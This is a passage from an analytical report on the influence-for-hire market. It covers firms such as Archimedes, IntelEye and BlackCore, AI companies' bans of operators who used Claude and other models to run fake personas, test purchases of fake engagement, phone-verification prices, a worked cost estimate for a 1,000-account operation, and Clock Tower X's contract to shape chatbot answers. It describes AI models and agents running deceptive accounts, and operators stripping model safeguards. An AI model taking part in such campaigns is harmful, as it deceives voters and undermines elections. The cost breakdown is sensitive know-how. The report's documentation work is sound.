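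Most of the activity targeted Nigeria, Senegal, Togo, Angola, Niger and Tunisia. However, researchers at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank that worked with Facebook on the case, found the most engagement in Malaysia. Some Pages posed as local news organisations with leaked documents to share. Many accounts pretended to campaign for a candidate and then voiced opinions that the candidate's real supporters would find offensive. Graham Brookie, who led the Atlantic Council team, found no single ideology in the material and concluded that the motive was money.

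On its website, Archimedes openly promised to "change reality" to suit clients and advertised software that could run an unlimited number of accounts. The firm did not immediately respond to the Associated Press. After the agency contacted it, Archimedes's chief executive asked a Swiss consultancy that listed him as an adviser to remove his biography from its site. Jonathan Klinger of the Israeli Digital Rights Movement thought Facebook often acted in haste, and warned that the company could face a legal battle if Archimedes had legitimate links to parties and candidates.

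Facebook said it banned Archimedes because the group existed mainly to deceive people. Its evidence convincingly identified Archimedes as the operator. The currencies used to buy the ads were weaker evidence of who the clients were, since the advertising records show how Facebook was paid, not who paid Archimedes.

### An operator with several clients

Six years later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) described a similar business. The AI company had banned a user who ran what it called "influence-as-a-service". The user controlled more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries, all outside the United States, and kept a separate set of political narratives for each client.

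The user had given each account a persona with its own political leanings. Claude wrote replies in the right language, drafted prompts for image generators and judged the results. It also decided whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore real people's posts, based on the persona and the client's objectives. Ignoring some posts probably mattered a good deal, because an account that answers everything is easy to recognise as a bot.

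The clients' narratives were mostly moderate, and the accounts aimed for steady, long-term contact. None of their posts went viral. Anthropic reports that the operation "engaged with" tens of thousands of real accounts, but this figure counts the accounts approached and does not show how many people answered or changed their minds. The narratives resembled those of state campaigns, although Anthropic could not confirm that a state was behind any of them. It did not name the operator or the clients.

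OpenAI had probably dealt with the same operator already. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, October 2025) linked an influence operation that Anthropic had exposed earlier that year, most likely this one, to an actor OpenAI had disrupted in 2024 under the name "A2Z". It used the case to show how operators switch between models, and credited Anthropic's detailed report with making the connection possible. A ban by one company had not ended the business, and the two companies recognised the overlap only because both had published their findings.

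OpenAI's reports describe other commercial or possibly commercial work. KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel* recounts that in 2024 OpenAI caught STOIC, an Israeli firm that mixed AI-written text with human writing, and that Meta also banned the firm. OpenAI's June 2025 report lists comment spamming, apparently from the Philippines, separately from covert influence attempts that might be linked to Russia and Iran. Engagement sellers also routinely sell bulk comments of this kind, so the comments alone do not show whether a political client ordered them.

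### IntelEye

Journalists and government officials exposed IntelEye, a company founded in Tel Aviv by former employees of the Israeli spyware maker NSO Group. It appears in the New York Times investigation of September 2026, which covered AI-run campaigns that US intelligence agencies and cybersecurity experts had traced to their sources. According to The Jerusalem Post's account of the investigation, IntelEye ran roughly 1,000 fake accounts to manipulate political discussion before the Israeli elections. It had built AI agents, programs that can operate software and complete tasks without constant instructions, on an open-weight model from China's DeepSeek. The agents published posts both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu.

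The company's co-founder, Maor Sellek, told the newspaper that "IntelEye does not operate influence campaigns". He described the work as defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards, and how to detect that misuse. He also said that IntelEye had bought 10,000 accounts for the agents, but only about 1,000 worked. The agents left comments to boost engagement, with little success.

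In reply, Sellek concedes most of the facts but disputes the purpose. Posting on both sides of an election would fit an experiment by researchers who did not care who won. It would also fit a company demonstrating its software to buyers of any politics. A contract or a sales pitch might show which it was, but The Jerusalem Post describes neither and names no client. Even if the work was research, real users were reading the comments during an election campaign, and nothing suggests they knew about the experiment.

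The Times investigation traced the Israeli campaigns to two private firms, and the identity of the second is less clear. IsraelInfo, a Russian-language news site in Israel, reported that the Israeli experiments came from private companies with no ties to the state, but did not name them. It added that the Times had pointed out Israel's appearance in Meta's latest threat report. The Israeli network in that report may belong to the second firm, but IsraelInfo does not say that it does.

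### Meta's report of August 2026

Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts, 4 Pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts belonging to the Israeli network. It judged the network to be an influence-for-hire operation, probably working for several clients. The targets included France, the United Kingdom, Australia, Iran, Togo, Gabon, Angola and the United States. Some accounts posed as local news sources, activists or religious organisations. To make their posts look popular, clusters of automated accounts added comments that an AI company's service had generated to fit each post.

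This network differed sharply from Archimedes. It had more than 1,200 accounts but only four Pages, and it spent around $100 on advertising. About 248,000 accounts followed its Instagram accounts and 32,500 followed its Pages, together roughly a tenth of the Archimedes following. Automated comments did much of the work that paid advertisements used to do, which makes the business cheaper and leaves the platform without the payment records that advertising creates.

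The reported follower totals may also overstate the audience, because a network that runs fake accounts can easily use them to follow its own pages. Viginum, the French government agency that monitors foreign online interference, examined a campaign against the left-wing party La France Insoumise (LFI) before the French municipal elections of March 2026. One of the campaign's Facebook pages impersonated a child-protection charity and had 1,900 followers, which Viginum judged to be inauthentic as well.

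Viginum concluded that the Israeli company BlackCore was probably behind the French campaign, though it could not establish the operators' exact role. It also found that BlackCore had no legal status as a company. Reuters had obtained undated BlackCore documents describing an African operation. When Reuters asked Meta about them, Meta said the network behind that operation was tied to the French campaign but, according to the Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, "stopped short of identifying a culprit".

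The August report does not name a firm either, whereas Facebook named Archimedes in 2019 on the day it announced the ban. The report's targets still overlap closely with the places where France suspects BlackCore of working, which L'Orient Today lists as New York, Scotland, Angola and Togo. Meta also mentions a small cluster of accounts aimed at New York's mayoral campaign. The two networks are probably wholly or partly the same. However, Meta describes the messages aimed at Angola as anti-government, while the Citizen Lab found BlackCore training the Angolan government's staff. One firm with several clients could do both, but two separate firms could also be responsible.

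Meta is more willing to name Russian organisations. It attributed one network of 69 Facebook accounts and 58 Pages to ANO Dialog, a state-linked non-profit founded by Moscow's city government, working with a Russian PR firm called US-Media. The network asked Moldovans leading questions under the name of an invented research institute and advertised the answers as statistics. It also placed flattering articles about Kirill Dmitriev, an envoy of the Russian president, on US news sites that publish for payment, while surveying Americans on what they thought of him. A client would want before-and-after polls as proof of results, but Meta did not say who received the answers.

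The report also shows that influence operations can pass work down to contractors and freelancers. ANO Dialog and Doppelgänger, the SDA's best-known operation, had both outsourced tasks to the same contractor. A separate network based in France and Spain spent about $21,400 on advertisements, mainly in French-speaking Africa, and Meta traced it to freelancers who were probably working for Russians. Meta also found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts in Pakistan, which it thinks somebody was ageing for later use. Meta classified them as fraud, and nothing ties them to an influence-for-hire firm, but such accounts are available to any buyer.

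### Several clients and opposing sides

Archimedes, the Israeli network in Meta's report and the user that Anthropic banned all worked on the politics of several countries at once. Meta and Anthropic inferred that the last two had several paying clients. Such a business can reuse its accounts, software and staff, and can survive losing one client. Takedown reports are good at showing this because investigators can identify an operator by the resources its campaigns share. When one group of accounts promotes a party in Togo and another attacks immigrants in Australia, nothing in the messages connects them, but shared devices or administrators may.

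Opposing messages from one firm have several possible explanations, and none of the cases below shows two rival clients paying the same firm. In the French campaign, the operators ran one website in the name of a dissolved Islamist group and another in the name of a Catholic nationalist movement, both for the same purpose. A third site listed LFI candidates as supporters of a supposed Muslim political programme. The fake Islamists praised that site, and the fake Catholics warned against it. The Archimedes accounts that embarrassed a candidate by pretending to support him worked in a similar way. IntelEye's posts for and against Netanyahu may have come from an experiment.

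### From drafting posts to running accounts

Influence operations have quickly come to use AI for more of their work. In 2024 the operations that OpenAI disrupted used its models to write and edit material that people then distributed. By early 2025 an operation was using Claude to decide how fake accounts should respond to strangers. In 2026 the Israeli network in Meta's report had connected its accounts directly to an AI service, and IntelEye's agents ran accounts themselves. US officials told the Times that the campaigns it investigated were among the first in which agents built on Chinese models handled every stage, from opening accounts to coordinating their messages.

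The officials made the strongest claims, and the other evidence is more modest. Sellek admitted that his agents' comments had achieved little, and IsraelInfo reported that the campaigns were still clumsy. As of August, Meta had not yet seen operators use agents extensively at scale. Kyle Crichton, a Georgetown University researcher whom the Times interviewed, expects such campaigns to become more common, partly because agents can pass for human users more easily than older bots. Models have improved so fast that later campaigns may be less clumsy than these first attempts.

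An AI company may see nothing suspicious in a request for a batch of slogans, but a user who has the model run the accounts must explain the personas, objectives and clients' preferences to it, and the company can read all of that. Anthropic learned much more about its operator's working methods than Facebook seems to have learned about Archimedes's. The more operators automate, though, the stronger their reason to run an open-weight model on their own machines, where no AI company can read their instructions.

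IntelEye's choice of DeepSeek shows how open-weight models limit what takedown reports can document. Adelson (2026), in *Disturbing and Especially Dangerous*, a report for the Israeli news site Ynet, notes that no company can switch off a model that somebody has already downloaded, and that operators in the campaigns the Times investigated had removed the models' safeguards. Platforms can still find the accounts, but the reports lose the prompts and drafts, which are the best evidence they can offer of what the operator intended.

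### Who is missing from the reports

Takedown reports cover only the operations that were caught. Archimedes was buying advertisements for seven years before its ban, and a count of exposed firms during that time would have left it out. Careful operators are probably still missing from the reports for the same reason. Meta argues that its methods remain effective because it found the networks in its 2026 report through behaviour and technical clues. That shows the methods can work against operators who use AI, but not how many operators they miss, since a network that left no such clues would not be in the report.

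The number of cases found in each country also depends partly on where investigators look. Most of the commercial firms in these cases are Israeli. Meta found the Israeli network while investigating suspected activity in that region, and a similar search elsewhere might have turned up other firms. Israel may well have an unusually large industry too, given its many former intelligence officers and spyware companies.

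Companies then decide what to publish. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had chosen its cases because they clearly illustrated emerging trends. That is a sensible way to warn people about something new, but readers cannot use the cases to work out how common it is. Meta's finding that every influence network in its August report used some generative AI has the same limitation. Meta may have left out less interesting networks, and it can only count the AI use it recognises. Still, the finding makes it hard to argue that AI remains unusual in this work.

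The companies also have some interest in how they present these campaigns. An AI developer gains from looking vigilant, and a platform gains from reporting that it stopped a campaign before many people saw it. Meta claims, for example, that its systems usually block Doppelgänger's advertisements before anyone sees them. Outsiders can check some of these claims. Meta publishes technical indicators, such as web addresses, that other researchers can use, and according to its report under the EU's disinformation code, qualified researchers can get data from removed networks through a special archive. Journalists and the general public cannot check the rest.

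Meta also publishes less often than it did. It issued monthly reports for most of 2020 and 2021 and quarterly ones from 2022. The next report after May 2025 came in December and covered two quarters, according to the updated list of its takedowns, and Meta now reports twice a year. The reports are long, but they also cover fraud, terrorism and spyware. OpenAI has published more often, with general threat reports in February, June and October 2025 and in February and June 2026, and a separate account of the Burke Institute campaign that August.

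The delay matters most around elections. France voted on 15 and 22 March 2026. Meta confirmed to Reuters in May that it had removed the network behind the campaign against LFI, after the reporters asked about it. Meta published its own report in August, five months after the vote, giving the number of accounts and its assessment that the Israeli network had worked for hire.

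## Test purchases, price tracking and counts of the market

Leaks and takedown reports don't give a good idea of how large the trade is or what it usually charges. Some researchers have tried to measure both by counting sellers, buying from them to see what arrives, or recording their prices every day. These methods mostly reach the bottom of the trade, the engagement sellers and account suppliers, because those businesses advertise openly and sell to anyone.

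### Counting the sellers

The most quoted figure comes from the University of Oxford, where Bradshaw, Bailey and Howard (2021), in *Industrialized Disinformation*, counted more than 65 firms that had offered social media manipulation as a service since 2018. They found firms doing this for governments or parties in 48 countries in 2020, up from 25 in 2019 and nine in 2017. They traced almost $60 million in spending on such firms since 2009, and suspected that the total was much higher.

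The 48 countries are those where firms had worked, and one firm can account for several of them, as Archimedes did in Africa. People who repeat the figures tend to confuse these countries with the places where the firms are based. *Disinformation-for-hire*, a post from CIMA, a Washington organisation that supports independent media, puts the 65 companies "in 48 different countries". Even Bradshaw and colleagues, in the summary on Oxford's website, call the countries 48 "instances".

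The Oxford team started from news articles, found by searching for words such as "bot", "troll" and "sock puppet". It added research literature and asked experts to check its drafts. A firm could enter the count only after a journalist, researcher or platform had exposed it, and only if it worked for a government, party or politician, so the count excludes smear campaigns that companies bought against competitors. The team read eight languages but relied on English-language reporting for some 35 countries, including Brazil, India and Indonesia. Some of the increase from 25 countries to 48 probably reflects reporters' growing interest in the subject. The count is now almost six years old.

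*Disinformation-as-a-Service* (Gouliev, 2026), published in August by CEPOL, the EU's police training agency, surveyed more than 25 marketplaces on the open web and 15 on the dark web instead of looking for scandals. Their sellers offered engagement, amplification and audience targeting as separate services. A marketplace may host one seller or hundreds, so these figures do not give the number of firms.

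The dark web may be only a small part of this market. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) found only 51 accounts from two sellers on one dark web market, four accounts on another and two on a third. Ordinary websites seem to carry far more of the trade. *DarkGram* (2024), a study of criminal channels on Telegram, found mentions of 4,051 websites selling followers, likes and other engagement on 51 platforms. That is about a hundred times Gouliev's number of marketplaces, though many of the sites may resell services from the same suppliers.

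Counting sites also doesn't measure their size. In October 2025 European police shut down a single supplier of phone numbers and seized 1,200 devices holding 40,000 active SIM cards, according to The Hacker News' *Europol dismantles SIM farm network* (2025). A survey would have listed that supplier as two websites. Surveys of shops will miss firms that meet clients through introductions, as Team Jorge did.

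### What €252 bought

NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Riga, has repeated much the same test purchase since 2019. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the latest round, which ran between September and November 2025. The researchers registered 28 fake accounts, four each on Facebook, Instagram, X, YouTube, TikTok, Bluesky and the Russian network VKontakte. They published 126 non-political posts and ordered engagement for them from ten sellers, mostly in standard packages such as 100 likes or 1,000 views.

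For €252 the researchers received 17,553 comments, 37,814 likes, 16,025 shares and 27,653 views, or about a quarter of a cent each. They also give €252 as the cost of a separate test with advertisements, so one of the two sums may be a mistake. They identified 30,011 fake accounts that had delivered the engagement.

Five weeks later the platforms had removed 50.4% of those accounts on average, against 13% in 2024. VKontakte had removed 96%, X 82%, YouTube and Bluesky 55% each, Facebook 39%, Instagram 22% and TikTok 4%. Bluesky was new to the experiment, and VKontakte's sudden strictness may have more to do with Russian controls on the internet than with fake engagement. Without those two platforms the average is about 40%, still a clear improvement on 2024.

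Removing a fake account does not always remove its engagement. VKontakte deleted nearly all the fake accounts, yet about 70% of the engagement was still there after four weeks. On X, 43% remained, and on Bluesky all of it did. For TikTok the researchers give two different figures, 83.13% in the text and 68.13% in a table. NATO StratCom COE's *How social media companies are failing to combat inauthentic behaviour online* reports that in the first round, in 2019, €300 bought 3,530 comments, 25,750 likes, 20,000 views and 5,100 followers on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube, and four in five purchases survived four weeks. On the same four platforms in 2025, an average of about two in three survived, but a smaller budget bought five times as many comments.

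Sellers also delivered more slowly, with about 76.5% of the engagement arriving within three days, compared with 96% the year before. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues read this as a sign that platforms were resisting, though sellers may also space out deliveries to look natural. User reports had little effect, as no platform removed more than a quarter of the fake accounts in a sample the researchers reported. TikTok, the only platform that discussed the findings with the centre, removed the fake activity from the posts it was shown but left it on the others.

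In the advertising test, the researchers spent €130 on campaigns run from purchased accounts, which drew 206,234 views, and €121 on 17,442 fake comments. Instagram let through more than three times as many comments as they had ordered, Facebook almost none and TikTok none. The platforms themselves sold the ads and found the audience, so a fake account with a small advertising budget could reach people whom bots could not.

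On X, €10 could buy 156,000 views. The same sum could pay for hundreds of AI-generated videos or thousands of images, and the videos would still be cheap if these prices were wrong by a factor of ten. The researchers also set up a system that wrote posts, made pictures and videos, and published them on all seven platforms without further human work.

The posts were deliberately harmless, so the experiment can't show how platforms would treat the same engagement on political posts during an election. The researchers also looked at what else the 30,011 accounts promoted, which was mostly cryptocurrency scams and commercial advertising. Some accounts followed Indian politicians, shared attacks on Argentina's president or amplified praise of the Chinese army, and the centre saw more of this political material than in earlier years. A politician with fake followers may not have bought them, though,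 because anyone else could have done so and a bot may follow popular pages to look like a person.

The accounts bought in these tests are also the crudest in the trade. Cyabra, a company that analysed fake accounts for the centre, describes a newer kind that joins real conversations under posts by journalists and influencers, using AI-written comments that fit the subject. Buying a package of 100 comments does not test accounts of this kind.

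### Following the payments

The researchers paid the ten sellers in cryptocurrency, about $230 in total on one day, and Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit tried to trace the money. It could reliably link four payments to a seller's own address. The other six went through payment companies that pool many customers' funds. A public blockchain shows money entering and leaving such a pool but not which customer it belongs to, so an investigator would need the company's help or a court order.

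The four addresses show what some sellers earn. One seller, which the centre calls RU1, received about $265,261 in 681 payments over 26 months, or roughly $10,200 a month. Another received about $123,714 in 1,307 payments over 28 months, and the other two received about $36,152 and $7,808. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues conclude that the market is large. The payments show a steady business, but $10,200 a month is about what a modest shop takes in. That figure is a minimum, since a seller can easily open more addresses. RU1's receipts were very high in 2024 and fell sharply after that year's many elections. The timing would fit political demand, but this is only one seller, and most of its money came through a payment company that obscured who the customers were.

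RU1's cryptocurrency address was at Binance, an exchange, so EU sanctions law may apply. Until 23 October 2025, Article 5b(2) of Council Regulation 833/2014 prohibited providing cryptocurrency wallets, accounts or custody to Russian nationals, Russian residents and companies established in Russia. From 24 October, the EU widened the ban to cryptocurrency services generally and to some other payment services. RU1's address was still receiving money on 30 October.

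A breach would also require that the part of Binance that served RU1 fell under EU law, and that the wallet's holder was Russian, lived in Russia or was a company established there. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues confirmed neither condition, although an expert they consulted thought the operator was based in Russia. Their labels for sellers do not necessarily match the sellers' locations. Any liability would fall on the exchange for serving a prohibited customer, and would not depend on the sale of fake likes.

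### The price of a verification code

Each new fake account normally needs a phone number to receive a verification code, and researchers at Cambridge use this requirement to monitor the market. In *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) analysed a year of prices from businesses that sell these codes after receiving them on their own SIM cards or virtual numbers. Their public online index covers more than 500 platforms in almost every country.

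Between July 2024 and July 2025, a verification code cost an average of $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. The average worldwide price was $0.10 for an X or Instagram code, $0.11 for TikTok, $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

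A listed price does not guarantee a working account. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large seller's codes worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. They think much of the gap comes from virtual numbers, which platforms have learned to recognise and block. Physical SIM cards look like an ordinary customer's phone but cost more to run.

According to the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index's *Methodology*, the team ranked 17 sellers by web traffic in spring 2023, concentrated on the top ten, and takes prices mainly from those that publish both price and stock without a login. The team suspects three of the top ten of reselling other sellers' codes. The average gives more weight to countries and platforms where sellers hold more stock. Relying on public prices is sensible for an index that updates daily, but it limits coverage to sellers that trade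 openly. Anton Dek, who co-led the study, notes that state operators often use their own infrastructure, though he suspects they still give some work to small sellers.

The Cambridge researchers compared code prices for eight platforms during the 30 days before 61 national elections. In the countries about to vote, prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. They found no such link for Facebook or Instagram. Their explanation is that Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so an operator who wants to pass for a local voter needs a local number. On Facebook, an account registered in Russia can comment on an American election and few users will notice.

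The explanation is plausible and fits both the platforms where prices rose and those where they didn't, but the sellers' prices don't show who was buying. Fraudsters exploiting an election, or a campaign sending bulk messages in its own name, would also increase demand, and a shortage of SIM cards would raise prices without any extra demand. The increases are also small in absolute terms, about 11 cents for an average Telegram code and 15 cents for a WhatsApp code. The study can't measure how many extra accounts were opened or what they posted.

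Some of these prices are already out of date. After Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, sellers suspended codes from Russian numbers in September 2025, which removed the cheapest country in the comparison. That December, the well-known code seller SMS-Activate went offline without warning, according to *The SMS-Activate Shutdown*, a blog post by its competitor verifysms.

### Two campaigns for an invented company

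Test purchases of whole campaigns are rarer than test purchases of likes. In 2019 analysts at Recorded Future, an American security company, invented a business and hired two people from Russian-language criminal forums, one to promote it and one to smear it. Their report, *The Price of Influence*, gives the cost as $1,850 for the promotion and $4,200 for the smear. Both campaigns were running in less than a month.

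The first contractor opened social media accounts for the company, gathered more than 100 followers on each and placed two flattering articles, one of them in a newspaper nearly a century old. The drafts were in such poor English that the analysts sent them back several times. The second contractor used older accounts to spread articles accusing the company of mistreating its employees, and newer accounts to repost them and befriend people in the target country. The contractor usually created a few thousand accounts for such a job, because platforms would ban many of them. The contractor also offered to file a false complaint accusing the company of human trafficking, which the analysts chose not to test.

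Both contractors sent price lists for placing articles. Prices were $100 to $250 for the cheapest sites, several thousand dollars for well-known technology and design titles, and $49,440 for a leading financial newspaper. The analysts bought nothing at that level, so they did not test whether the sellers could deliver. A seller might have had a contact at such a newspaper, or might have planned to take the money and disappear.

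Recorded Future spent $6,050 on two small campaigns against a fictitious company with no customers, staff or reputation. The purchase shows that anyone with a few thousand dollars could find willing contractors in 2019, but not whether the smear would have hurt a real company. Kallioniemi's *How we’re being manipulated on social media* describes how the journalist Jack Brewster paid $105 on the freelance site Fiverr in early 2024 for a propaganda site that produced its articles automatically, without writers.

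### What a thousand accounts would cost

Published prices allow an estimate of what the raw inputs of an influence operation cost. Suppose an operator wants to keep 1,000 fake accounts running for six months, publish 2,000 AI videos and buy some popularity on TikTok. If platforms remove half the accounts every five weeks, as they did on average in the NATO experiment, the operator needs about 2,500 replacements, or 3,500 working accounts in total.

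The most recent list prices for engagement come from a survey by Surfshark, which sells privacy software and has an interest in alarming people. *Cost of fake engagement on social media isn't the issue* (Davison, 2026) reports TikTok prices per thousand of $1.40 for views, $68 for shares and $140 for comments. Followers cost at most $20. These prices are much higher than the lowest in Riga's test, so they are a cautious basis for the sum.

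| Input | If 90% of codes work | If 21% of codes work | Price from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codes for 3,500 US accounts at $0.26 | $1,010 | $4,330 | University of Cambridge |
| 2,000 AI videos, at 200 for €10 | $120 | $120 | Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues |
| 1 million views | $1,400 | $1,400 | Davison |
| 10,000 comments | $1,400 | $1,400 | Davison |
| 10,000 shares | $680 | $680 | Davison |
| 20,000 followers | $400 | $400 | Davison |
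| **Total** | **$5,010** | **$8,330** | |

The sum assumes the buyer pays for codes that fail. It excludes text, which costs very little to generate, and the servers and internet connections that keep accounts separate. Different assumptions would change it by thousands of dollars, not millions. With Japanese phone numbers, the cheaper total would be about $23,000. IntelEye, the Israeli company with AI agents, said only about a tenth of the accounts it bought had worked. At that rate, the codes would cost $9,100.

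The true figure could also be lower. *Identity Amortization* (2026), a paper on the cost of creating many false identities, notes that one phone number can verify several accounts. In the older prices it uses for Google accounts, a code cost 14 cents and a SIM card between 14 and 42 cents. If each card verifies five accounts, the number costs between 3 and 8 cents per account, so multiplying the price of a code by the number of accounts gives too high a figure. Reuse would also help explain why Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found finished Instagram accounts on sale for less than one euro cent.

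Clients pay far more than the total in the table. Team Jorge asked for about €6 million for one African election, roughly a thousand times as much. Its 2015 quotation of about $200,000 for eight weeks, with travel, was much smaller but still at least 24 times the total, for a third of the time. Bradshaw and colleagues found almost $60 million in actual spending, but they don't break it down by what the money bought. Nobody has published a contract alongside the firm's own costs, so the following explanation of the gap is partly guesswork.

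Labour is the easiest part to estimate. A Team Jorge associate said one person could run 300 profiles, so 1,000 accounts would need four people. At the $340 a month that the Fazze employee earned in Moscow, four people would cost about $8,200 over six months, as much as all the inputs in the more expensive column. At $5,000 a month, they would cost $120,000. These estimates exclude writers, analysts and managers.

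Keeping fake accounts going also costs money, because ageing and maintaining them takes staff time. The table assumes that a banned account is replaced with an empty one, without the original's followers, friends or history. Surfshark's security chief, Tomas Stamulis, told Davison that fake views stay on a post after a platform removes the bots, whereas comments disappear with the accounts that posted them. That is one reason comments cost so much more. A client who wants a believable community for an entire campaign needs accounts that survive.

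Access probably explains more of the highest fees than either. One article at the upper end of the 2019 price lists would cost more than all the inputs in the table. A television item or a hacked Telegram account has no list price, and Hanan offered both. Firms also bundle their services. *Фейки, боты и «правильные» комментарии* (Antipov, 2026), an article for the Russian site SecurityLab, describes BlackCore selling personas, content, artificial boosting and analytics as one ready-made package.

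The remainder is margin, including whatever a firm charges for secrecy and for the risk of exposure. It may be very large, because clients can't easily compare prices in a hidden market and seldom know what the inputs cost. Hanan's €6 million was also only an asking price.

Because of this gap, an attempt to price these firms out of business, for example by banning SIM farms, would hurt engagement sellers immediately but barely affect a firm with a government client. A thousand Instagram followers sell for $20 at most, while a thousand Instagram codes cost about $100 at the Cambridge average, so a seller who pays that price must already use each account at least five times to break even. If every price in the table rose tenfold, the total would be between $50,000 and $83,000, or about one percent of what Hanan asked for.

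## Interviews, public contracts and the firms that work in the open

Outsiders can only guess how Team Jorge would have spent its fee, but other parts of the trade are less secretive. Some people who make political content for money have described their work to researchers, and American law requires certain firms to file their foreign contracts with the Justice Department. Some companies advertise paid posts or AI-generated influencers on their websites.

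### What creators told researchers

Researchers were interviewing paid operators years before generative AI. *Architects of Networked Disinformation* (Jonathan Corpus Ong and Jason Vincent Cabañes, 2018) described a hierarchy in the Philippines. Advertising and public relations strategists at the top took on political work project by project, alongside campaigns for ordinary brands. Influencers, some of them anonymous, passed the messages to large followings, and lower-ranking workers ran fake accounts that made the messages look popular. People excused the work, for instance by treating it as a sideline or insisting that the real trolls were somebody else.

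For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 72 people about AI around the 2024 elections in Taiwan and India. The 35 in Taiwan were all "defenders", such as fact-checkers, journalists and officials. The 37 in India included both defenders and creators, such as political consultants, influencers, advertisers and founders of AI studios. Defenders in both places had expected people to use AI mainly for deceptive attacks on candidates, but saw few such attacks.

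Daepp and colleagues reserve the word "deepfake" for a hidden attack, such as a speech altered to include a controversial remark. Most of what they saw was easier to recognise as AI, or friendlier to the politician it showed. Indian creators cloned candidates' voices to make them sing, and made parodies that pasted opposition leaders into a Bollywood scene. Candidates also authorised AI versions of themselves, including speeches dubbed into other languages and holiday greetings in a cloned voice, and viewers might not realise they were synthetic.

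Creators gave practical reasons for making the AI obvious. Ritwick Shrivastav, a political consultant, made a deliberately cartoonish picture of a candidate and said that people who understood the message did not care whether the image was real. Others feared the law. Political clients were starting to approach Divyendra Singh Jadoun, founder of the studio Polymath Synthetic Media Solutions, when a fake video of a film actress caused a national outcry, and he stopped creating for a time. He later put a visible watermark on his work. Balram Vishwakarma, who runs a marketing firm and a popular Instagram page, said that his industry was so small that he would lose future jobs if he got a reputation for shady work.

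A watermark shows viewers that a clip was made with AI, but not who paid for it, so a consultant can openly use AI and still hide the client.

The creators valued AI mainly because it let them do more with the same staff. One influencer said ChatGPT's captions were more varied than a hired writer's, so fact-checkers were less likely to notice that posts pushing a hashtag were sponsored. People still did the posting because their labour was cheap. One consultant used AI to make videos of messages that would once have been text or pictures. Shrivastav, a north Indian, could work anywhere in the country because local staff used ChatGPT to translate their messages to him.

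Campaigns could get this material to voters by hiring influencers, paying content farms or sending messages directly on encrypted apps. One interviewee paid a service to comment on her behalf, then discovered that the same accounts had earlier posted for the party she opposed. Her story comes closer than any of the takedown reports to showing one operator selling to rival sides.

The study covered only people who agreed to talk, and many let the researchers use their names, so it probably missed those with the most to hide. Several founders of AI start-ups described turning down requests they thought unethical, so clients were asking for such work, but the study cannot show who accepted it. The researchers interviewed no creators in Taiwan, and fear of local police would not restrain a firm abroad. AI video has improved greatly since 2024, but better models do not remove the legal and reputational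 worries that the Indian creators described.

### Clock Tower X

Public contracts give firmer figures than interviews do. Clock Tower X, an Ohio company led by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, registered under the US Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) in September 2025. It was to run a campaign in the United States for Israel, whose stated purpose in the filing was to combat antisemitism. The German branch of Havas, a French advertising group, was the intermediary.

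Shaw (2025), in *Israel’s New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT*, reported that Havas would pay the firm $6 million on Israel's behalf, at $1.5 million a month for four months. Each month the firm had to produce at least 100 original pieces of content and 5,000 variants of them, with 80% tailored to young audiences. It also had to deliver 50 million paid impressions (showings of an advertisement) at an average of less than $2 per thousand.

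At that price, the most impressive-sounding target, 50 million impressions, cost less than $100,000, or under 7% of the monthly fee. The firm may have bought far more than this minimum. Fifty million fake TikTok views would cost $70,000 at the list prices in Surfshark's survey. A client willing to advertise openly can therefore reach real people for not much more than the price of bots.

Israel soon raised the budget, which Sludge's *How Trump's Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran* (2026) put at $9 million after an update in December. In June, Clock Tower X (2026) filed an agreement listing $4.5 million a month from April to October, or $31.5 million. Together with the roughly $15 million the firm had already received, this matches the $46.5 million given in Responsible Statecraft's *Israel targets X users, right-wing media with $2 million ad push* (2026). The June filing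 gives much less detail than the original contract. Each month's entry reads only "Digital Advertising", and in the space for a full description of its activities, the firm wrote "Activities consistent with the registration". The agreement was also two months late, as it is dated 2 June and covers work from 1 April.

An earlier filing covers the first $15 million, of which Parscale's firm passed $13 million to other companies, according to The Intercept's *Ex-Trump Campaign Chief Funneled Millions of Israeli Government Money* (2026). SparkFire, which makes AI chatbots, received $6 million. A firm run by the Republican strategist Mike Shields received just under $5 million for media placement, polling, consulting and advertising. More than $500,000 was spent on advertisements with a subsidiary of Salem Media, a conservative Christian broadcaster where Parscale is also an executive. None of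 the people or companies responded to The Intercept. The filing does not show how much the subcontractors spent or kept.

The contract also provided for websites "to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations", according to Responsible Statecraft, the online magazine of the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank. This means the firm would publish pages that might influence how ChatGPT and similar systems discuss Israel. Poulson counted nine brands, with names like Allyvia and FactSignal, in *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager*, and the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites* later put the number of sites at 11 or more. A line in each site's footer names Clock Tower X and the State of Israel, though at first glance the sites appear to belong to independent organisations.

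The firm labels other material too. Clock Tower X's *This is how we keep America safe* (2026), an e-mail asking readers to share an advertisement about Iran, has the same notice in capitals. An article from Allyvia that favours an American-owned nuclear facility in Israel has the notice at the bottom.

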